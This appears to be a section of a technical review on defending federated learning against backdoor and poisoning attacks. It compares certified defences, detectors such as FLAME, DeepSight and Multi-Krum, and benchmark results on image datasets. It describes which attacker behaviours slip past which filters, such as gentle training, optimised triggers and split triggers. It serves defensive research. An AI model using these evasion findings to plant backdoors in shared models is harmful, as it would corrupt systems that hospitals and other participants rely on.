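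FLCert loses accuracy because each model learns from only a few clients. Splitting the clients into more groups can protect against more attackers but makes each model worse. Small federations gain little protection. For example, ten hospitals split into five pairs could tolerate at most two malicious members, and only if all five models agreed.

Each client trains only its own group's model, so its workload doesn't have to increase. In one test, FLCert reached 99% of its best certified accuracy with the same work per client as ordinary training. However, the server has to store all the models and run them on every input. Small groups also weaken secure aggregation, because in a group of two, either client can subtract its own update from the combined one to recover the other's.

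A second version of FLCert samples groups of clients at random and lets them overlap. With 100 clients and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups, so the server trains models for only a sample of them and estimates the vote. On CIFAR-10, where the server trained only 20 models, this version couldn't certify any predictions against even one malicious client. Fang and Chen left this kind of defence out of their tests because training hundreds of models would have taken too much computation.

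#### Mixing different clients in each group

Random groups can work badly when clients have very different data. If one group contains only clients with images of 0s and 1s, its model will be wrong about every other digit. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to give every group a mixture of data. Each client first trains for one pass through its data, and the server clusters the resulting updates to estimate which clients have similar data. The server then forms each group from clients in different clusters.

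The tests used 100 clients, each holding images from two of ten classes. On MNIST, with 50 training images per client, the mixed groups kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients, while FLCert did so with up to two. Accuracy without an attack was about 90% for both, but grouping similar clients together reduced it to 27%. When eight clients carried out actual backdoor attacks, the mixed groups lowered the average success rate by about 50% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST compared with FLCert. This advantage sometimes disappeared with ten or more attackers, who could control half of the 20 groups.

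The certificate is weaker than FLCert's in one respect, because it assumes that a malicious client affects only its own group even though the server forms the groups from the clients' updates. FLCert groups clients by hashed user IDs, so an attacker can't change the grouping. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could manipulate its update to influence its own cluster. Because the server clusters all the updates together, such a client might also change which groups honest clients join, and so alter several models at once. The certified figures therefore hold only if the attacker can't change the grouping. The clustering occasionally failed even without an attacker, producing 25 groups instead of 20 in one of ten runs at each of two data sizes on Fashion-MNIST.

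### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy can certify a single federated model against any behaviour by a limited number of clients. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, clip each client's update and add enough noise for training to satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for whole clients. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the average confidence in the top two labels over many training runs, the prediction can't change while there are fewer than *K* malicious clients:

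$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

In a test with 200 clients and only two MNIST digits, the best setting was ε = 0.63, which certified some predictions against about four malicious clients. Accuracy without an attack was 97%. The number of certified attackers is so low because, with the test's δ of 0.0029, the formula gives a *K* of only 4.5 even for complete confidence in one label, and 2.3 for 95% confidence. Reducing ε raises the maximum *K* but requires more noise, which makes the model less confident. Skewed data also lowered the number of attackers the method could certify against.

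Unlike CRFL's, this certificate doesn't require a convex loss, and it allows attacks in every round. But estimating the average confidence required training 1,000 separate models, and using them all for prediction would also use 1,000 times the privacy budget of one model.

The certificates described so far compare a clean and a poisoned model on the same input. If that input contains a trigger, they guarantee that the poisoned model gives the same answer as a clean one, but not that the answer is right, because a large trigger might cause a clean model to make a mistake too. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers changes to both the training data and the test input with one certificate, by combining random training with noise on the test input. For example, if the training data is split into 100 parts with a model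 for each, ten altered examples can affect at most 10% of the models, and the noise on the input limits how much a small trigger can change the outputs of the rest.

The method produced certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but in centralised training. Its guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how many training examples an attacker adds or removes, or on how much the attacker changes them. A malicious client in a federation can poison all its examples or send an update that no data would produce, so a federated server would need a guarantee based on the number of malicious clients instead of the number of examples.

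## How the defences compare when tested under the same conditions

Most of the results so far come from teams proposing a defence or an attack, and each team chose its own data, attackers and triggers. A benchmark runs many defences against the same attacks. BackFed is the most relevant here because it gives the attacker control of a tenth of the clients and draws clients at random. In its CIFAR-10 tests, a simple backdoor worked more often against FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator than against plain averaging.

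A second benchmark from 2025 ranks FLAME among the best defences. The two benchmarks' results differ partly because their attackers behave differently, and attacker behaviour affects most of these defences more than their original papers suggest.

### Five detectors on CIFAR-10

Dao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, with moderate skew (a Dirichlet α of 0.5) and at most 500 images each. Ten clients were malicious, and the server drew ten of the 100 at random each round. Each test started from a clean model that had trained for 2,000 rounds and was 74% accurate. The defence then ran for 300 rounds without an attack, so that training could adjust to it, before a 300-round attack began. During the attack, each malicious client the server drew poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every training batch.

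The table gives results, in per cent, for a fixed pixel trigger. Attack success is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Precision and recall cover only rounds with at least one attacker, and the false-alarm column covers rounds with no attackers.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | – | – | 58.2 |
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 39.3 | 84.2 |
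| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 25.6 | 68.2 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 5 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0 | 12.2 |

(The false-alarm figures come from a separate table that doesn't name its dataset, but they roughly fit the precision and recall on CIFAR-10.)

FLDetector had exactly the same precision and recall against all five attacks in the benchmark. It may have flagged the same five clients, two of them malicious, regardless of the attack.

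### Multi-Krum's advantage

Multi-Krum did best by far, but it had information that no real server would have. It extends Krum, which scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours. With *n* updates, *f* of them malicious, the score of update *i* is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to it. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring ones.

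Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers in each round, and it rejected exactly that many updates. Its precision therefore equals its recall, and it raised no false alarms in rounds without attackers.

Multi-Krum can reject an honest client instead of the attacker even when the number of attackers is known. In the earlier example with skewed data, nine honest clients sent values from −0.7 to 0.9 and the attacker sent 1.0. With *f* correctly set to 1, each client's score is the sum of seven squared distances. The honest client at −0.7 scores 5.40 and the attacker scores 4.35, so Multi-Krum rejects the honest client.

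Lian and colleagues tested Multi-Krum without giving it the true number of attackers. They set *f* to 2 in every round, although the average was 0.4. Multi-Krum accepted about 5% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and attack success was 9.4%. The exact number may therefore matter less than it seems, at least when the assumed number is too high.

### When filtering helps the attacker

A filter can strengthen a backdoor if it rejects honest clients more often than malicious ones. Suppose that a share *p* of the clients in a round are malicious, and that the filter catches a share *r* of them and wrongly rejects a share *q* of the honest ones. The malicious share of the accepted updates is then

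$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

This is lower than *p* only if *r* is greater than *q*.

In a BackFed round with at least one attacker, about one client in seven is malicious on average, so flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 14%. FLAME and DeepSight both had lower precision, so the malicious updates must have looked more typical than many of the honest ones. FLAME's precision and recall imply that it rejected more than 40% of honest updates in these rounds but only 11.5% of malicious ones. By the formula, this raised the attackers' share of the average from about 14% to about 21%.

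BackdoorIndicator caught two thirds of the malicious updates but also rejected around nine in ten of the honest ones. This left so few clients that the attackers' share of the average rose to at least 30%.

The server's learning rate may also help explain why attack success was higher with a defence than without one. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate slows a backdoor down. They set the rate to 0.1 for methods that use one, but don't list those methods. If plain averaging used the low rate and FLAME didn't, the rate would have slowed the backdoor in the undefended model but not in the one FLAME defended. The results also have no error bars, so small differences between defences mean little.

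### Optimised triggers

The benchmark also included an attack that splits the trigger among clients, one that bases the backdoor on rare images, and two, A3FL and IBA, that optimise the trigger against the current model. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Defence | Split trigger | Rare images | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
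| FLAME | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| DeepSight | 24.3 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 2.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 100 |
| FLDetector | 30.4 | 41.9 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100 |

Dao and colleagues write that optimised triggers defeat every detector, with success rates of 60% to 100%, but in their own table BackdoorIndicator held A3FL, which uses such triggers, to 17.2%.

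However, BackdoorIndicator must have rejected nearly every client to get that result, because its recall against A3FL was 93.5% and its precision was 12.9%. A server that rejects every client keeps its old model, which blocks new backdoors but also stops the model from learning. In training without an attack, BackdoorIndicator's main-task accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 71% to 74% for the other detectors. Li and colleagues, who proposed Coward, measured false-alarm rates of 23% to 58% for BackdoorIndicator under a simple attack in their main comparison, so the near-total rejection here may come from unsuitable settings or a mistake in the code.

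IBA succeeded every time, even though Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator caught 99%. Its trigger worked on up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images before any client had poisoned the model. An optimised trigger can exploit weaknesses that a clean model already has, which filtering updates can't remove. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't always mean that a detector missed the attackers.

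### A different ranking on FEMNIST

The ranking changed when Dao and colleagues switched to FEMNIST, which has 3,550 clients, each with one person's handwriting. The server drew 30 clients per round, about three of them attackers. Against the fixed trigger, DeepSight's recall rose to 93.7% and its precision to 58.1%. Multi-Krum's recall fell to 26.3%, even though it was still given the number of attackers.

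FLAME caught 69.4% of malicious updates, but its precision was only 13.5%. FLDetector's precision was 10.6%, about what random flagging would achieve. The FEMNIST table doesn't include attack success, so it's unclear how much DeepSight's better detection weakened the backdoors.

The detector that did best was Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and DeepSight on FEMNIST. DeepSight may have improved partly because each FEMNIST round had several similar attackers, which would make them easier to group. The two tests also used different data, models and numbers of clients, so we can't tell from them which change mattered.

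Dao and colleagues don't report detection results for FreqFed, AlignIns, CrowdGuard or CRFL. Dai and colleagues retested FreqFed under similar conditions and also found much weaker protection than the original paper reported.

### Why the scores fall below the original results

FLAME and DeepSight reduced most backdoors to near zero in their designers' experiments. Several differences in the test conditions probably contributed to the gap.

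Results can depend on the number of attackers in each round. In the original tests of FLAME and DeepSight, 20% to 40% of clients were often malicious. With one or two attackers among ten clients, a clustering algorithm may find no separate malicious group.

The malicious updates were also less conspicuous than in many early attacks, which enlarged an update so that it would dominate the average in a single round. Dao and colleagues tested this older kind of attack separately. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 99.4% of the time against plain averaging, 0% with clipping, and 0.8% with trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. When malicious clients sent ordinary-sized updates over 300 rounds, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time with clipping and 82.6% with trimmed mean.

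Krum, by contrast, held the long attack to a 5.1% success rate, but the single-round attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. All the malicious clients took part in that round, and their enlarged updates were closer to one another than to the honest ones.

About a third of the rounds had no attacker. A filter that rejects honest clients in those rounds discards updates that would have helped erase the backdoor. FLAME's false-alarm rate of 39.3% is close to the 40% that its original results imply.

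Software errors also make comparisons harder. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for 3DFed calculates DeepSight's cluster distances wrongly, which makes DeepSight look much weaker than it is. The official code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly less effective once Dao and colleagues corrected this. They acknowledge that their own versions of the defences may contain errors too. For example, FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings.

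### FLPoison: every client in every round

FLAME did much better in FLPoison, a benchmark from February 2025. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round, so the server always faced the same number of attackers.

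The table shows averages over seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors. Each cell gives attack success followed by main-task accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7 / 89.6 | 57.9 / 64.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 / 92.7 | 8.6 / 68.0 |
| FLAME | 22.2 / 95.3 | 17.9 / 67.8 |
| DeepSight | 35.7 / 96.1 | – |
| CRFL | 76.0 / 88.3 | 63.4 / 53.9 |

FLAME and Multi-Krum both lowered attack success a lot without hurting accuracy. The benchmark has no DeepSight results for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 because the defence's settings caused errors in those tests.

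FLAME was much less effective when the data was skewed (non-IID). On MNIST, the average success rate of attacks against it was 12% and 6% with the two training methods on IID data, and 30% and 40% on non-IID data. FLPoison concludes that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

CRFL gave practically no protection. This is consistent with its certificate, which covers a single round of poisoning with a faint trigger, because most of these attacks were persistent and used visible patterns. The result suggests that CRFL's noise gives little protection against attacks outside the certificate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was also 10 points lower with CRFL than with plain averaging.

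The averages combine strong and weak attacks, so a defence could have a low average and still fail against the attack an operator should worry about most. Across all defences on CIFAR-10, a standard pixel trigger succeeded 74% of the time on average, while another attack in the set succeeded only 5%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also measured how long each defence took to combine the updates. DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging, mainly because it runs every model on thousands of random inputs. Krum, Multi-Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long. These multiples make the delays seem longer than they are, because averaging a small model takes almost no time, but DeepSight's running time is still an obstacle for large federations.

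### Six weaknesses in published tests

The benchmarks disagree with the original papers often enough to raise the question of how teams usually test defences. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning of all kinds and identified six recurring problems:

- Around 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, a dataset so easy that a model can resist an attack without any help from the defence.
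- About half used IID data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot.
- About 40% used a slow training method in which clients send a single gradient per round. Training then takes more rounds, which gives the attacker more opportunities.
- Only 24% tested large federations in which the server draws a small sample of clients each round.
- About 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels.
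- Only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences against untargeted attacks with 20% of clients malicious. With federated averaging, trimmed mean lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but far more on CIFAR-10, so testing on MNIST alone would have overstated how well it works.

The contrast was even sharper for FLDetector, which identified every client correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues think FEMNIST's honest updates are so varied that malicious ones blend in. They also built an adaptive attack that keeps malicious updates close to those FLDetector predicts. With federated averaging, FLDetector missed all the attackers on three of the four datasets, even when they made up only 5% of clients. FLDetector uses the same prediction errors to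 detect backdoor attacks, though these tests did not include any.

The third defence, FedRecover, rebuilds a poisoned model from stored updates after the server has identified the attackers. In one test it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80%. Storing the updates for one MNIST run took about 200 GB.

The sixth problem matters especially for filters, because overall accuracy might hardly change if a filter kept rejecting the same unusual client. In a related example from Khan and colleagues, one class of CIFAR-10 images had ten times as many training examples as any other. Overall accuracy was 68%, but the average over the ten classes was only 52%. None of the detection results in BackFed show which honest clients lost influence or how well the final model worked for them.

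Research on backdoors outside federated learning has similar gaps. In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few papers considered attackers who knew the defence or reported how much computation the defence needed.

### What a split trigger leaves behind

Tests of split triggers can also mislead if they use only the complete pattern. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that tested a split-trigger attack and found that none measured the model's response to single pieces of the pattern.

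A November 2026 study separated the effect of splitting a trigger from that of using more attackers. In paired runs with the same clients, data and order of selection, it compared one attacker using the whole trigger, four attackers each using the whole trigger, and four attackers each using one piece. The study comprised 875 runs, including variations on this design.

Using several attackers instead of one raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the test. When the number of attackers stayed the same and both versions had equally good settings, splitting the trigger among the attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points. This fits the BackFed results, in which a split trigger did worse than a fixed one when the server chose clients at random.

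The models trained on pieces learned several partly working triggers instead of one combined trigger. In 19 of 60 models, a single piece worked at least 80% of the time. When the attackers trained on the whole trigger, no single piece worked that well. A defence could therefore stop the complete pattern but leave a piece of it working.

In the one test of that risk, Lian and colleagues repaired backdoored models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. No model stopped responding to the whole trigger while still responding to a piece of it. But with one arrangement of the pieces, the split backdoor still worked 58% of the time after the repair, compared with 35% for the whole-trigger version. Most published tests use a different arrangement.

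The study also retested FLAME in a set-up similar to BackFed's, with CIFAR-10, 100 clients, ten drawn per round and an α of 0.5. FLAME caught about 78% of malicious updates, compared with 11.5% in BackFed. The attack succeeded 28% of the time with the whole trigger and 9% with the split one.

A likely reason is that malicious clients in the study by Lian and colleagues made six passes through their data per round while honest ones made two, which should make the malicious updates stand out. Li and Dai had already found that FLAME catches attackers who train intensively but misses those who train less. Only four of the 100 clients were malicious, so the attackers also had fewer chances to get an update past the filter.

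### Inspecting updates or hiding them

Most of these defences can't run under secure aggregation, because they need to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and C is malicious. A and B share the number 5, A and C share −2, and B and C share 3. The first client in each pair adds the number, and the second subtracts it:

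| Client | Update | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 + 5 − 2 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 − 5 + 3 | −1.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 + 2 − 3 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | | 1.2 |

The server gets the correct total, but it can't work out from the values which client sent the large update. It can't measure cosine distances, check signs or clip a single client's update.

Without secure aggregation, the server can see each client's update, which can reveal information about the client's training data. The operator then has to choose between protecting clients from the server and protecting the model from clients. Sharing updates with the server may be acceptable for a few hospitals that trust it and have a contract, but it's harder to justify for millions of phones.

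BaFFLe and CRFL avoid the conflict by working only with the global model. Neither can identify the malicious client, and there is only weak evidence that either works against persistent or careful attackers.

CrowdGuard and the private version of FLAME inspect individual models without showing them to the server's operator. They keep more of the information that a filter needs, but CrowdGuard requires special hardware and the private version of FLAME is very slow.

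ProtegoFed's clients filter their own data, so ordinary training could then use secure aggregation. However, the server would first need access to a summary of each client's data.

Even a server that can see individual updates could miss an attack if it examines them one at a time. Lian and colleagues describe attacks in which several clients coordinate so that each update looks harmless but their total carries the backdoor.

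### What combining defences adds

The best evidence for combining defences comes from methods that pair a filter with clipping. AlignIns needed clipping to stop a backdoor on non-IID data, and DeepSight's clipping weakened the complex backdoors that its filter missed.

But a filter that misclassifies updates can cancel the benefit. In the fixed-trigger test by Dao and colleagues, attack success was 48.9% with clipping alone and 84.2% with FLAME, which filters, clips and adds noise. In the study by Lian and colleagues, it was 71.5% with clipping and noise but no filter, and 27.7% with FLAME. FLAME's filter caught few attackers in the first test and most in the second. The clipping limits and noise levels also differed, so neither comparison isolates the filter's effect.

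Bulyan is one of two combinations in FLPoison that build on Krum. It selects updates with Krum's scores and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. On CIFAR-10, average attack success was 11.3% with Bulyan and 9.0% with Krum alone, so the extra step didn't help.

Bucketing shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and then applies Krum to the group averages. The attack success rate against it was 63.1%, higher than against plain averaging. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the server groups them in pairs, as many as four of the ten groups can contain an attacker, making it harder for Krum to select a clean one.

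Using two filters and rejecting any client that either one flags catches more attackers but also rejects more honest clients. If each filter catches 80% of attackers and wrongly rejects 20% of honest clients, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96% of attackers but reject 36% of honest clients. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because filters that measure similar things will tend to miss the same attackers and reject the same unusual clients.

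Combining defences that act at different stages is more promising. ProtegoFed and FreqFed together stopped an attack that got past each of them alone, and retraining on clean images helped FLAME against a very well-informed attacker. Each result comes from a single test by a team promoting its own method. Neither BackFed nor FLPoison tests combinations of defences designed by different teams. BackdoorIndicator and FLAME would be an obvious pair to try, since they tend to miss different attackers.

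### The defences side by side

The table compares the main defences. The share of attackers is the limit implied by a defence's design or proof. If no limit is known, it is the share used in the defence's tests. For filters, it applies to the clients in each round. A dash under secure aggregation means the defence is for systems in which no server combines updates.

| Defence | What it inspects | Data needed | Computing cost | Works with secure aggregation? | Share of attackers | Known failure |
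|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqFed | Low frequencies of local models (static) | None | One DCT per model, then clustering | No | Under half | Attacks lasting hundreds of rounds |
| ProtegoFed | Gradients of single training examples (mixed) | Clients' own | About 1% of training time | Only after the filtering stage | Largest group of clients must have mostly clean data | Malicious clients that skip the filtering |
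| ZORRO | Low frequencies of client-side updates (static) | None | Under 10 seconds per proof for a million parameters | – | 20% in the main tests | 37% attack success on MNIST |
| TASER | Frequencies of a client's own gradients (static) | Clients' own | DCT on a few batches; sends less data | – | 20% in tests | Keeping too many frequencies |
| AlignIns | Directions and signs of updates (static) | None | 0.13 seconds per round | No | Under a third in its proof | Loose limits on the scores |
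| FLDetector | Each client's past updates (static) | None | Approximate Hessian; stored updates | No | No reliable limit | Skewed data; clients that rarely take part |
| DeepSight | Output layer, and scores on random inputs (both) | None | About six minutes for 100 models of 20 million parameters | No | Under half | Few attackers per round on CIFAR-10 |
| BaFFLe | Global model's errors (dynamic) | Clients' own | Ten clients test about 20 models | Yes | Under half of the testers, fewer if honest ones make mistakes | Backdoors with no side effects on ordinary inputs |
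| CrowdGuard | Hidden layers of local models (dynamic) | Clients' own | 30 seconds per client for 20 models | Uses enclaves instead | Under half | Attackers who persist for 300 rounds |
| BackdoorIndicator | Accuracy on a planted task (dynamic) | Unrelated images | Brief extra training each round | No | No honest majority needed | Rejects many honest clients; optimised triggers |
| FLAME | Directions and lengths of local models (static) | None | Low; up to 1,000 times more in the private version | Only the two-server version hides updates | Under half | Attackers who train gently |
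| CRFL | Votes of noisy model copies (dynamic) | None | 1,000 model runs per prediction | Yes | Depends on the trigger and size of the attack | Repeated attacks; visible triggers |
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates (static) | None | Compares every pair of updates | No | Just under half, if the server knows the number | Caught only 26% of malicious updates on FEMNIST |
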